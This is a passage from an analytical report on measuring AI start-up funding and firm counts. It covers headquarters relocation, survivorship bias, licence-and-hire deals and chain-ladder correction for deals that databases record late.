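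Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, said for years that it had no headquarters. Rajan's list of the largest European deals of 2025 places it in Malta, with a €1.9 billion round. PitchBook's total for southern Europe rose from €4.2 billion to €6.6 billion that year. If PitchBook includes Malta in the region, that round alone accounts for almost 80 percent of the increase. Binance is not an AI firm, but one AI company with an unclear address could distort a small country's total in the same way.

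### How often firms move

EIB's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) uses "relocation" for firms that move their holding company, legal headquarters or executive team abroad. Moving the holding company changes a firm's legal domicile, but its engineers may all stay where they are.

Weik (2023), in *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape*, traced the headquarters of European start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2014. Of 11,066 firms, 555 had moved to another country, which is 5 percent, although the thesis gives the share as about 6. Of these, 86 percent went to the United States, and the median firm was three years old when it moved. Movers made up 14 percent of the sample's total value, measured when firms went public, so recording firms in the wrong country affects money totals more than firm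 counts.

Other studies found lower rates. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate at 3.3 to 4.3 percent for European firms with venture capital and 0.3 to 0.5 percent for similar firms without it. Funding databases therefore mainly cover the firms most likely to move. In *The new argonauts*, Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack (2024) compared 16 downloads of the VentureXpert database that they had collected over 20 years and found that 1,078 firms, or 1.4 percent, had moved between countries.

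The 1.4 percent figure is low partly because the sample covers the whole world, including US start-ups, which seldom leave. The method also detects moves only when VentureXpert corrects its records, so I would treat the figure as a minimum. Movers raised $60 million on average, more than three times as much as firms that stayed, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Do Startups Make International Moves?* They therefore accounted for more than 4 percent of the money raised.

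The studies also seem to disagree about whether staff move along with the headquarters. Weik used listing documents to locate the employees of firms that went public. Firms that had moved employed 56 percent of their staff in the United States and 35 percent in the founding country, while firms that had stayed employed 92 percent in the founding country. Weik concludes that a headquarters move is a good sign that the company has really left. Domnick and colleagues found that 97 percent of movers with venture capital kept some operations at home, and that only about three-quarters of chief executives moved.

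Both findings can be true. A firm with a third of its staff in the founding country has moved only partly. Weik's figures also come from successful firms that were typically 11 years old when they listed, so they had had years to hire Americans. In the first year or two after a move, nearly all the engineers may still be in the old country, and many of today's AI start-ups are that young. Researchers can check this directly by mapping employees, as Brown, Fisher and colleagues (2022) did for 3.8 million employees of more than 67,000 US companies in *An Analysis of Employment Dynamics at Venture-Backed Companies Between 1990 and 2020*.

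A firm's location can change quickly. Butterfly Effect, which makes the AI agent Manus, started in China and launched the agent in March 2025. Within months it moved its headquarters and part of its technical team to Singapore and laid off most of its remaining staff in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company. The next month China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules, including those on technology exports.

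A database downloaded in early 2025 would list Manus in China, and one downloaded that autumn would list it in Singapore. By the end of the year, anyone counting firms by ultimate parent would have had a reason to consider the United States. In the Chinese review, officials cared about where the staff had developed the technology rather than any of these labels. A headquarters field can't show that once the company has moved.

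### How a new address rewrites the past

Vendors rarely keep firms' old addresses. Staff at VentureSource, a venture database formerly owned by Dow Jones, told Weik that they treated a headquarters location as fixed, did not look for changes, and overwrote the old location when they learned of a new one. Weik believes that other vendors work similarly.

When a firm moves, the current count for each place is wrong until the vendor updates the firm's record. The update then makes the past figures wrong by moving the firm's earlier funding to the new location, as when the invented company Tarnfield's Toronto funding became Boston funding. Poolside, which is developing a language model that writes software, started in the United States and moved its headquarters to Paris in 2023, according to Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2025). A table sorted by current headquarters would credit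 France with any money Poolside raised before the move.

Overwriting also creates false trends. Suppose 1,000 European AI firms received their first funding in 2015 and another 1,000 did so in 2025. If 5 percent of the 2015 group later moved to the United States and the vendor recorded every move, a download today would show 950 European firms for 2015 but nearly 1,000 for 2025, because few of the newer firms have had time to leave. The number of newly funded European firms would appear to have grown by about 5 percent when it had not changed.

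The easiest way to track address changes is to save a dated copy of the database every year and compare the copies. An analyst without old copies can use Weik's method. For firms with a European address, Weik's team checked where the headquarters was when the firm was sold or closed, or in 2021 if neither had happened. For firms with an address elsewhere, it checked where the headquarters was at the firm's first funding. The team used company websites, news reports, LinkedIn, Crunchbase and the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages, and accepted a move only if business registers confirmed it.

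This method still misses firms that left Europe before their first funding and never had a European investor. Some AI founders leave at that stage.

### The UK gap in 2025

The OECD reports $13.8 billion of venture investment in UK AI firms for 2025, more than twice the $5.9 billion of private AI investment that Stanford HAI reports using Quid. Stanford HAI's category should be broader, because it includes private equity as well as venture capital. The OECD reports that three deals worth $6.7 billion together made up about half of its UK figure, but it does not name them.

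Since the three deals average $2.2 billion, at least one was that large or larger. The table below lists the most likely candidates, with other currencies converted to dollars. The loan figures come from Tech.eu's *From big rounds to broad momentum* (2026) and the equity figures from Rajan. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* also puts Revolut's late-2025 round at $3 billion.

| UK financing in 2025 | Approximate size | Business | Type |
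|---|---|---|---|
| Revolut, November | $3.0 billion | Banking app | Equity, including a sale of existing shares |
| CityFibre | $3.0 billion | Fibre broadband | Debt |
| Propel Finance | $2.0 billion | Lending to businesses | Reported with debt and equity rounds |
| Nscale, September | $1.1 to 1.5 billion | Cloud computing for AI | Equity |
| Revolut, August | $1.0 billion | Banking app | Equity |
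| Isomorphic Labs, March | $0.6 billion | AI drug discovery | Equity |

The range for Nscale arises because PitchBook's figure appears to combine two rounds that Tech.eu lists separately.

Only Revolut's November round and CityFibre's loan exceed $2.2 billion. Unless Preqin recorded some AI round at a far higher value than other vendors did, at least one of the OECD's three AI deals went to Revolut, a bank, or CityFibre, a broadband company.

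Two combinations come near $6.7 billion, but neither matches exactly. CityFibre, Propel and Nscale total between $6.1 and $6.5 billion. Nscale, Revolut's November round and a $2 billion Revolut round that Dealroom recorded for the third quarter, according to FF News' *UK Venture Funding Surges to Multi-Year High*, total the same. But TechRound described the $2 billion round as still to close, so it was probably an early report of the November round, in which case this combination counts the same money twice. The three deals remain unidentified.

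Differences in which companies each source labels as AI best explain the gap. PitchBook tags Revolut as fintech, cryptocurrency, mobile and software, but not as AI. TechRound counted only three AI companies among the 12 UK deals above $100 million in the third quarter: Nscale, Signal AI and CuspAI. The OECD's keyword search could include a bank that mentions "machine learning" or a broadband company that mentions "data centre".

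Without the three deals, the OECD's UK total would be $7.1 billion, close to two other counts. DIGIT reports $7.9 billion of venture capital for UK AI start-ups. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, found that AI companies took 44 percent of the £12.3 billion invested in smaller UK businesses (Bacudo 2026, *AI firms take record 44% of UK small business funding*). That share is £5.4 billion, or about $7.1 billion.

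Deal type may explain part of the gap. The OECD excludes deals that Preqin calls "Secondary Stock Purchase", in which existing shareholders sell their shares and the company receives nothing. Revolut's November round included such a sale. If Preqin filed the whole round as an ordinary funding round, the full amount would remain in the OECD's data. Stanford HAI reports minority stakes separately from private investment, so Quid could have excluded the same deal from the $5.9 billion even if it had labelled Revolut an AI company.

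Where each firm is placed explains much less of the $7.9 billion. Rajan puts Revolut, Nscale and Isomorphic Labs in the UK. A vendor could make a case for moving Isomorphic to its parent's country, ElevenLabs to New York, or even Nscale to Norway, where it runs a data centre. Placing these last three firms outside the UK would account for about $2.4 billion, but Quid is unlikely to have moved them all.

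The three deals also bring the UK almost level with China in the OECD's figures, where China has $13.9 billion. Without them, the UK has about half as much as China, as it does in Quid's data.

### Recording places so that others can check them

An analyst should record several places for each firm, with dates. The simplest format is a separate table with one row per place, listing the firm, the kind of place, the country and city, the start and end dates, and the source. Manus would have a headquarters row for China that ends in 2025 and another for Singapore that starts that year. A row for a parent company's location should start when the purchase takes effect and end if a regulator reverses the purchase.

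Checking 30,000 firms by hand is unrealistic, but checking the largest deals covers most of the money. Quid recorded 344 private AI investments above $100 million in 2025, which one person could check in a few weeks. In the OECD's data, deals of that size made up about 73 percent of AI venture investment.

The place to assign a firm depends on the question. A count of the start-ups each country produces should use the headquarters at founding. Funding totals should use the headquarters on the date of each round, so that a firm's later move doesn't shift earlier funding to another country. The location of technical staff is the best guide to where expertise is. A government deciding whom it could regulate also needs to know the training site and the ultimate parent, because it may have power over one but not the other.

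Reports should give any national ranking under at least two of these choices. For example, the UK leads China in newly funded AI companies by 172 to 161. If 7 percent of the UK firms had US owners, as in The Data City's list, counting by ultimate parent would remove 12 of them and put China ahead by one. This is only a rough estimate, since newly funded start-ups are less likely than older firms to have a foreign parent, and China would lose some firms too. But a lead this small depends on the rule for placing firms, and a careful report would call the two countries level.

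## Keeping closed, bought and renamed firms in the count

Even an accurate list of firms and their locations goes out of date. Companies close, are bought, change their names or lose the staff who built their models. Databases record these events less reliably than funding rounds, because companies announce rounds to attract attention but often close without public notice.

The resulting survivorship bias distorts counts in two ways. Some failed firms stay listed as active, which inflates the number of firms operating today. Other firms enter the database only after they succeed, so earlier generations of firms look smaller and more successful than they were.

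Together, the two errors exaggerate growth. Suppose a country had 500 AI firms five years ago and has 800 now, an increase of 60 percent. If a database holds only 450 of the earlier firms and lists 900 as active today, the number appears to have doubled.

### Closed firms that still count as active

Kaplan and Lerner report the best-known measurement, from an earlier study by Maats and colleagues. That study used outside sources to find the real outcomes of investments made by 40 venture funds started between 1993 and 2003, then compared them with the entries in VentureXpert and VentureSource. Both databases understated failures. VentureXpert showed fewer than 10 percent of the investments as defunct, when more than 20 percent were.

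Applied to 1,000 firms, those rates leave 900 on the active list when only 800 are operating:

excess = (true closed share − recorded closed share) ÷ (1 − true closed share) = (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 12.5 percent

The excess was at least that large, since the recorded share was below 10 percent and the true share was above 20 percent. It also grows as firms age. If 400 of 1,000 firms have closed and the database still records only half of the closures, it lists 800 firms as active instead of 600, an excess of 33 percent.

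These figures describe databases from before the AI boom, but PitchBook's documentation suggests that the problem persists. PitchBook's *VC Exit Predictor* (2023, updated June 2026) explains a model that predicts whether a start-up will be sold, go public or do neither. Because many failures are never publicly reported, PitchBook assumes that a company with no venture round for more than six years has either failed or become self-sustaining. PitchBook also says it has no reliable data on when venture-backed companies fail.

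Of the 51,876 companies in the model's data, 54 percent were in this "no exit" group or had a recorded failure. That isn't a failure rate, because the group includes both bankrupt firms and profitable ones that no longer need investors.

An AI start-up that last raised money in December 2022 and closed in 2024 without reporting it would not count as closed under PitchBook's six-year rule until the end of 2028. *The H1 2026 Shutdown Report* (2026), from SimpleClosure, a company that handles the paperwork of closing start-ups, gives a median of 2.28 years from last raise to closure across all sectors. At that pace, an unreported closure would go uncounted for about 3.7 years under a six-year rule. If 100 AI firms closed this way each year, a list of active firms built on that rule would contain around 370 closed firms at any time.

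Databases can list even the most valuable start-ups as active based on old evidence. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) reported that 41 percent of US unicorns at the end of 2025 had not raised money since at least 2022. Some are profitable and don't need to, while others can't find investors.

Exit data don't show which firms have failed. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026) defines an exit as a public listing or the sale of a majority of the shares, and leaves out bankruptcies. An analyst who subtracts exits from the number of funded firms therefore still counts the bankrupt ones. *Optimal Embeddedness and Governance in Biotech Venture Capital Syndicates* (2025), a study of 11,680 ventures in PitchBook, used a status flag with three values: listed, acquired or still private, so a failed firm was either missing from the sample or counted as private.

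Closure services are another source, but SimpleClosure's records, for example, cover only firms that pay for an orderly shutdown. In the first half of 2026, AI companies took 86 percent of US venture money but made up only 14.4 percent of the firms that SimpleClosure closed, down from 17.7 percent two years earlier. The low share may only reflect their youth, since the median AI company that it closed had incorporated in 2024. SimpleClosure's report is also inconsistent on whether the number of AI closures fell. It describes the lowest number of AI closures in the company's history, but attributes the falling share entirely to more closures among other firms.

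### Firms that enter the record late

Failed firms leave less evidence, so a search of public sources finds mostly successes. *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) measured this for chip companies. Its full list had 390 successes and 942 failures, a success rate of 29 percent. Public sources had enough dated evidence to evaluate 69 percent of the successes but only 25 percent of the failures. Among the 501 companies that remained, the success rate was 54 percent. A database profile requires less evidence than this kind of evaluation, so the bias in an ordinary company list is probably smaller. But the full list also misses any chip firm that failed without leaving a trace.

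Crunchbase also tends to miss firms that have failed. *Are Investors Biased Against Women?* (2021) points out that Crunchbase started in 2007, so it probably lacks many firms that had failed by then. *The Science of Startups* (2023) says that firms that fail early are likely to be under-represented at any date. Neither study estimates how many are missing.

The UK list of 4,392 AI organisations shows how a list compiled late can miss firms that have closed. Ashraf and colleagues record 448 registrations from 2000 to 2010 and only one dissolution. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6 percent of US private firms founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later, and that only about a third survive for ten. Even if AI firms are much more likely to survive, one dissolution in eleven years is implausible. The list was compiled from a recent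 directory and company websites, so a company that disappeared in 2008 had little chance of being included.

Recorded dissolutions rose from 27 in 2020 to 101 in 2024, and Ashraf and colleagues forecast 316 for 2030. Part of the rise is real, because there are more firms that could fail. But the list is also more complete for years closer to when it was compiled, so the recorded rise is too steep.

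Finding companies late can change conclusions about an industry's growth, as it did for quantum technology. In 2022, a list of 441 quantum technology companies suggested that the founding of new firms had peaked in 2018. Seskir, Koçak and Aydinoglu (2026), in *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026*, searched again and found 1,092 companies that had started with a quantum focus, including older firms that the first search had missed. The new count showed no lasting peak, and 2025 was the largest complete year, with 146 new companies. Seskir and colleagues warn against assuming a fixed delay in discovery, so an analyst can't correct the counts for recent years by adding a standard percentage.

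Lists that record firms on entry are a useful check because they include firms that later fail. The start-up programme Y Combinator admits companies in batches and keeps a public directory of them. RocketList's *YC mortality table* shows 24 percent of the 2019 companies and 12 percent of the 2023 companies as inactive. Similarly, 23.6 percent of the firms on the quantum list founded from 2015 to 2019 are closed or possibly inactive. RocketList cautions that its table is not a cohort study, and some inactive firms may still be labelled active. Still, a list of AI firms from 2018 to 2020 needs checking if it shows almost no closures.

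### When the team leaves and the company stays

Some AI companies lose the people who matter most and go on operating. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its leaders and some of its researchers, but does not buy the company. Four such deals involved well-known AI firms:

| Company | Who hired its leaders | Reported payment | What the company did next |
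|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Sold AI services to businesses under a new chief executive |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | Carried on with a much smaller staff |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Kept its chatbot service running, then went bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Agreed to sell its product and brand to Cognition within days |

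OpenAI had been negotiating to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, for about $3 billion. When the talks ended, Google hired chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff for its DeepMind division. It took no stake in the company, according to Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. The $2.4 billion also covered several years' pay for the people who moved, according to EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding*, so it is not the price of the company or of its technology.

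Three days later Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, announced that it would buy the rest of Windsurf. Newsio's *Cognition to buy AI startup Windsurf days after Google poached CEO* (2025) reports that the purchase would include the intellectual property, product, trademark, brand and remaining staff, and that Cognition did not disclose the price.

Google's deal does not count as an exit under PitchBook-NVCA's definition, because Google did not buy a majority of the shares. Cognition's purchase could count, but without a value, since PitchBook-NVCA does not estimate undisclosed prices. An analyst who follows these rules would record one acquisition of unknown size and leave out Google's $2.4 billion.

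A company's recorded status can be correct and still mislead. Character.AI was operating until 2026, but its founders returned to Google in August 2024, so using the bankruptcy to date the loss of its leading researchers gives a date more than two years late. Inflection creates a similar problem for a count of model developers. It had trained its own models, and its record stayed open even though most of the people who trained them worked for Microsoft after March 2024.

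Smaller versions of these deals are common. In an acquihire, a buyer takes over a start-up mainly for its staff and often drops the product. PitchBook counted 322 acquihires in AI and machine learning in 2025, up from 181 in 2024, according to SimpleClosure. A database may later list the start-up as acquired, closed or still operating, depending on how the parties arranged the deal and whether anyone reported it.

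### AI firms inside companies with another label

In early 2026 SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, for $250 billion. It then agreed to buy Cursor, a four-year-old maker of coding software, for $60 billion in shares. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build.

These purchases can push a total in either direction. If a vendor files SpaceX under aerospace and marks xAI and Cursor as acquired, an analyst who selects independent AI companies misses both, although their staff still build AI. If the vendor labels SpaceX as an AI company, the total value of AI companies includes all of SpaceX, which went public at $1.7 trillion, although the price of xAI was about 15 percent of that. The safest approach is to keep each subsidiary as its own entry, with its own label, and record the parent separately.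 Analysts can then exclude subsidiaries when counting independent companies and include them when counting organisations that build AI.

Exit statistics need similar care, because a company that exits is no longer venture-backed but can still be working on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for public listings by mid-2026. When they list, a search limited to private companies will drop them.

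Companies also enter AI from other fields. Seskir and colleagues found 15 companies that had left quantum technology, several of them for AI. One, Qubrid, advertised quantum-computing services in 2023 and now emphasises AI model services and computing infrastructure. A search today would count Qubrid as an AI firm from the year it was founded, though it moved to AI later. Seskir and colleagues avoid this by using archived web pages to record each company's earliest known activity separately from its current one.

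### Dated statuses and signs of life

Statuses can go in the same kind of dated table as places, along with the date when someone last confirmed each status. In December 2026, "operating, confirmed March 2023" is a much weaker claim than "operating", and the confirmation dates show which firms to check first.

Records should also date each name a firm has used. Windsurf was formerly Codeium (Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo, *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP*), so a search for either name alone can miss part of the firm's history. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which tests a system for evaluating start-ups, used Crunchbase copies from January 2022 and September 2025 and kept former and current names in separate fields. A company registration number is an even better way to link a firm's records, because it normally stays the same when the name changes.

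Company registers provide official dates of closure. Ashraf and colleagues took company statuses from Companies House, the UK register, and reduced its many categories to two. They counted firms as dissolved if the register had removed them or if they were in liquidation, administration or a voluntary arrangement, and counted all others as active. This method is easy to repeat but can misclassify firms. A company in administration may still be trading while its administrators look for a buyer, and a company in a voluntary arrangement usually is still trading. A company with no staff or sales can stay active on the register for years if it files its paperwork.

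The meaning of a status also varies by country. Sayari, which sells corporate data, counts as many as 17 company statuses in China. SimpleClosure notes that US states where a company has registered to do business list it as active until it formally withdraws. A register is therefore better evidence that a company has closed than that it is still operating.

Signs of life can help with the rest. The *AI Startup Survival Tracker*, one person's public project, follows 578 AI start-ups, most of them from Y Combinator. It scores each on seven signals:

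- whether its website works
- how recently the Internet Archive captured the site
- blog posts
- activity on the code-sharing site GitHub
- hiring
- news coverage
- hand-written notes

In May 2026 it rated 51 of the companies as likely dead and 24 as thriving. It put another 389, or two-thirds, on a watchlist, so the signals did not settle most cases. A website can stay up long after the staff have left, and a healthy company with a few large customers may have no reason to blog.

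Treating firms as closed only because no new activity is recorded can also misclassify firms that are still operating. *4369 Startups Founded in 2018 Where Are They Now* (Walker, 2025) counted any US start-up in its sample as closed if it had not raised a priced funding round by January 2025. Walker acknowledged that this might slightly overcount closures. It would include a firm that lived on its own sales, or on SAFEs that had not yet converted into shares.

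Checking a sample by hand avoids relying on any single rule. It works best when the analyst groups firms by the age of the latest evidence, since the closures will be concentrated among firms that have been silent longest. Suppose a database lists 4,000 AI firms as active, and the analyst checks 100 from each of three groups:

| Latest dated evidence | Firms listed as active | Operating, out of 100 checked | Estimated number operating |
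|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years old | 2,000 | 97 | 1,940 |
| Two to four years old | 1,200 | 80 | 960 |
| Over four years old | 800 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 4,000 | | 3,300 |

The list overstates the number of operating firms by 700, or 21 percent. The margin of error on the 3,300 is about 140 firms.

Late entry needs a separate correction, because checking the listed firms cannot reveal the missing ones. If the data include the date the vendor created each record, the analyst can compare founding years fairly by counting only firms recorded within, say, two years of their founding. This removes some real companies, but by the same rule in every year. The dates also allow a comparison of firms recorded early and late. If 70 percent of those recorded late are still operating, against 45 percent of those recorded early, survival rates for the whole list are too high.

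### Following the technical team

For questions about where people can build capable AI, the team needs its own record, separate from the company's. Windsurf's two records diverge within days:

| Date | Company | Technical team |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 July 2025 | Independent | At Windsurf |
| 11 July 2025 | Independent, with its technology licensed to Google | Chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers leave for Google DeepMind |
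| 14 July 2025 | Cognition announces purchase | The remaining staff are to join Cognition |

A short list of technical leaders and main researchers is manageable for model developers and the largest start-ups, whereas tracking every employee of every firm would take too long. Research papers give authors' employers at the time of publication, and LinkedIn profiles and company announcements help date later moves. When a team splits, as Windsurf's did when some employees joined Google but most did not, the analyst should record how many people went to each place instead of assigning the whole team to the most famous employer.

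## Correcting for deals that are reported late

Databases are slow to record funding rounds as well as closures, so the most recent period in a download almost always looks too small. Gowder, writing for SSTI, a US non-profit that promotes regional innovation, noted that the first PitchBook and NVCA figures for 2024 had 936 fewer US venture deals than those for 2023. The gap has narrowed in every later version of the data. The table gives the figures for both years from the NVCA yearbook (2025), which uses PitchBook data, and from three later PitchBook-NVCA reports: *Venture Monitor Q4 2025* (2026), *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026) and the report for the second quarter of 2026.

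| Vintage | Deals in 2023 | Deals in 2024 | Shortfall in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14,765 | 14,320 | 445 |
| December 2025 | 15,379 | 15,250 | 129 |
| March 2026 | 15,464 | 15,377 | 87 |
| June 2026 | 15,475 | 15,407 | 68 |

Between the first and last rows, PitchBook added 1,087 deals to its 2024 count, an increase of 7.6 percent, and most of the apparent fall from 2023 disappeared. The fall had looked larger because deals from 2023 had an extra year to be reported.

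Late reporting affects seed deals most. They are small, often unpriced and seldom in the news, and many reach a database only when the company announces its next round and mentions the earlier one, so an outside vendor may learn of them years late. Even Carta, which manages companies' share records, learns of some deals weeks late. Its *State of Private Markets* counted 1,373 rounds in the last quarter of 2024, slightly fewer than in each of the previous two quarters, but warned that the total would probably rise as start-ups logged recent deals.

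The date printed on a table doesn't always show when its data was retrieved. NVCA's *Yearbook* (2026) gives two counts of US seed deals for 2025, 5,049 in the main text and 4,724 in the appendix, both marked "as of 12/31/2025". PitchBook most likely produced the appendix figures some weeks before those in the main text. An "as of" date like this marks the last deal date that a table covers, so analysts should also record the day they downloaded the data.

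### Closing dates and announcement dates

A round closes when the investors and the company complete the contract, but the company may announce it much later. Crunchbase dates a Series A by its announcement, according to Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) in *PHBench*, a test of whether launches on the website Product Hunt predict later funding. Their rule of thumb is that the round closes one to three months before the announcement, but they did not measure the gap. PitchBook's lists of large deals give the closing date.

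Suppose an AI company closes a round in November 2025 and announces it in February 2026. A series based on announcement dates counts the round in 2026 permanently. A series based on closing dates counts it in 2025, but anyone who downloads the data in January 2026 will miss it. Closing dates therefore describe the market's timing better than announcement dates, but lead to larger revisions.

If deals close evenly through the year, a reporting delay of one to three months moves between 8 and 25 percent of a year's deals into the next year's total, and between a third and all of a quarter's deals into the next quarter's. In annual totals, deals from the end of the previous year largely replace those lost to the following one, so the net effect is small unless the market is changing fast. With growth of 30 percent a year and a two-month delay, an annual total based on announcement dates would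 be about 4 percent too low.

When an analyst merges databases, the same round can appear twice with dates three months apart, because one database may record when the round closed and another when it was announced. Matching records on company and amount, within a window of about four months, catches most of these duplicates. For US rounds with a Form D, the analyst can use the date of first sale to determine when the round closed.

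### How much the counts grow

The best-known estimate of the lag comes from *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases* (Hathaway, 2019), which compares PitchBook's yearbooks for 2014 to 2018 to see how much each year's deal count grew between editions. A year after first publication, seed counts had risen by 15 to 18 percent, early-stage counts by about 14 percent and late-stage counts by about 11 percent. Later revisions were much smaller, at one or two percent a year for seed deals.

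Hathaway advised caution because the comparison used only a few editions. PitchBook was also getting better at finding deals in those years, which raises counts for past periods just as late reporting does. Hathaway therefore left out the 2014 edition and discounted the early seed revisions.

These figures are now old. PitchBook has since added a separate stage, venture growth, for rounds from about Series E onwards. Unpriced rounds have also spread: NVCA put them at 45 percent of deals in 2024, up from 28 percent in 2021. The 2025 and 2026 yearbooks allow a new estimate, because both count the deals of 2024:

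| Stage | 2024 deals in the 2025 yearbook | 2024 deals in the 2026 yearbook | Change | Hathaway's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed and seed | 4,633 | 5,510 | +19% | +15 to 18% |
| Early | 4,818 | 4,711 | −2% | +14% |
| Late | 4,006 | 4,200 | +5% | +11% |
| Venture growth | 838 | 786 | −6% | Not separate |

Seed deals are still reported late, by slightly more than Hathaway found. The other stages have changed a great deal. The number of early-stage deals fell, which late reporting can't cause, so PitchBook must have moved some to another stage or year, or deleted them. Correction factors for single stages therefore reflect both late reports and reclassification. Moves between stages cancel out in the total for all deals, which rose by 6.5 percent.

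Late reporting now matters more in the second year too. The seed count for 2023 rose by 10.6 percent between the two yearbooks, although it was already a year old in the first. The count for 2022 rose by 2.4 percent. The spread of unpriced rounds could explain the slower reporting.

The undercount is largest for the most recent quarters. NVCA first recorded 1,028 seed deals for the last quarter of 2024, but its 2026 appendix lists 1,279, which is 24 percent more. The count for the first three quarters of 2024 rose 16 percent. A chart of quarterly seed deals will therefore usually end in a dip, even in a steady market.

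Late reporting changes dollar totals less than deal counts, because the deals reported late are mostly small. The value of US venture deals in 2024 was $215.4 billion in the 2025 yearbook and $215.2 billion in June 2026, even though more than a thousand deals had been added. Large totals can also fall. PitchBook-NVCA first put the value for 2025 at $339.4 billion, then cut it to $321.6 billion in the next quarterly report. Moving one round the size of Anthropic's $15 billion deal of late 2025 into the following year would account for most of that cut.

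### The chain-ladder method

The simplest remedy is to drop the newest period, as Ihlamur and colleagues did with 2025 when they compared funding rates by year. But a government or forecaster often needs the newest year most. Insurers face the same problem with accidents that customers have not yet reported, and they estimate the total with the chain-ladder method. Applied to deals, the method assumes that recent ones will be reported at the same rate as earlier ones.

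The analyst needs several vintages of the same count and arranges them by deal year and by age. The figures here are invented:

| Deal year | First published count | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,173 |
| 2024 | 1,200 | 1,402 | |
| 2025 | 1,100 | | |

Let C(i, k) be the count for deal year i, k years after first publication. The development factor f(k) measures how much counts grow between age k and age k + 1:

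f(k) = sum of C(i, k + 1) ÷ sum of C(i, k)

Both sums cover only the deal years that have a count at both ages. For the first year that means 2023 and 2024:

f(0) = (1,150 + 1,402) ÷ (1,000 + 1,200) = 1.16

f(1) = 1,173 ÷ 1,150 = 1.02

Dividing one sum by the other gives larger years more weight than averaging the separate ratios would. The analyst then multiplies each year's latest count by every factor still ahead of it:

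- 2025: 1,100 × 1.16 × 1.02 ≈ 1,302
- 2024: 1,402 × 1.02 ≈ 1,430
- 2023: 1,173, with no factor left to apply

The latest counts suggest that deals fell by 22 percent from 2024 to 2025. After the correction, the fall is 9 percent.

A real database would keep adding deals after the second year, so the analyst may need to raise the estimate by another one or two percent. The method also can't correct for deals that nobody ever reports.

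The yearbooks supply only two vintages, so each factor for US seed deals comes from a single ratio: 1.189 for the first year, 1.106 for the second and 1.024 for the third. Applied to the 2026 yearbook, they give:

| Deal year | Seed deals recorded | Seed deals after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,658 | 5,790 |
| 2024 | 5,510 | 6,240 |
| 2025 | 5,049 | 6,800 |

The recorded counts fall every year, while the corrected counts rise every year.

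The corrected level for 2025 is probably too high. The count of all US deals for 2023 grew by 4.2 percent in its second year, but the count for 2024 had grown by only 1 percent halfway through its second year. If the second-year seed factor is half as large as before, the estimate for 2025 drops to about 6,470. With a first-year factor of 1.15, the bottom of Hathaway's range, it drops further, to about 6,260.

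The direction of change is more certain, because the second- and third-year factors apply to both 2024 and 2025 and cancel out, leaving only the first-year factor. Seed deals fell in 2025 only if that factor is below 1.09. Estimates of it range from 1.15 to 1.19, which implies growth of 5 to 9 percent. A careful analyst would report that growth along with a range of roughly 6,300 to 6,800 deals.

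With more vintages, the spread of the separate ratios gives a better range. The analyst can also test the method by predicting the newest vintage from the older ones and comparing the prediction with the actual counts. Neither step protects against the main danger, a change in the vendor's methods. For example, if PitchBook improves its search for seed deals, old counts will jump once, and factors that include the jump will overcorrect later years.

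### Forecasts that may already include late deals

PitchBook also publishes estimates of how many deals will eventually be recorded. The quarterly figures in NVCA's 2026 appendix add up to 14,716 recorded deals for 2025, while PitchBook-NVCA estimated 16,709. The estimate added about a third to the recorded count for the last quarter and 8 percent for the other three.

These estimates are also revised. The estimate for 2025 was 17,021 deals in the next quarterly report and 16,348 in the one after. GamesBeat's *U.S. tech venture exits showed signs of life at end of Q2* reported a first estimate of 4,001 deals for the second quarter of 2025. The 2026 appendix lists 3,584 recorded deals for that quarter. An analyst who compared the two figures without noticing that the first was an estimate would see a 10 percent fall.

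The distinction matters for a forecast by PitchBook's analysts. In *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, Stanford, Zheng and colleagues (2025) counted 4,154 first-time financings of US companies in the first nine months of 2025. They multiplied this count by 4/3 to project 5,539 for the year, just below the 2021 record of 5,722.

If 4,154 were a raw count, the projection would be too low. Using the seed revisions as a guide, with 24 percent for the newest quarter and 16 percent for the two before it, the nine-month count would grow by about 19 percent, to 4,940. Scaling by 4/3 also assumes that the last quarter matches the average of the others. In 2023 and 2024 the first nine months contained 77 percent of the year's seed deals, so a multiplier of 1.30 fits better:

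4,154 × 1.19 × 1.30 ≈ 6,430

The correction adds almost 900 deals, which raises the count from just below the previous record to well above it. The correction could be even larger, given the 40 percent rise in first financings that Hathaway found for 2017.

But 4,154 probably already includes an estimate of late deals. The chart it comes from includes estimated deals, and in PitchBook's similar charts the figure printed for the newest year is the estimate. PitchBook-NVCA's later report, for the end of 2025, estimated that first financings would "nearly hit the highs of 2021", which fits 5,539 but not 6,430. Adding a lag correction would most likely count the late deals twice.

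The figures for 2026 are harder to reconcile. PitchBook-NVCA estimated 5,674 first financings in the first half of the year, more than the projection for all of 2025. US deals of all kinds totaled 9,646 in that half, a pace only 18 percent above 2025. If both figures are right, follow-on rounds must have fallen by about a quarter in a year of record investment. A change in how PitchBook counts first financings, or an error, seems more likely than a sudden doubling of first financings.

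### Comparing first prints with first prints

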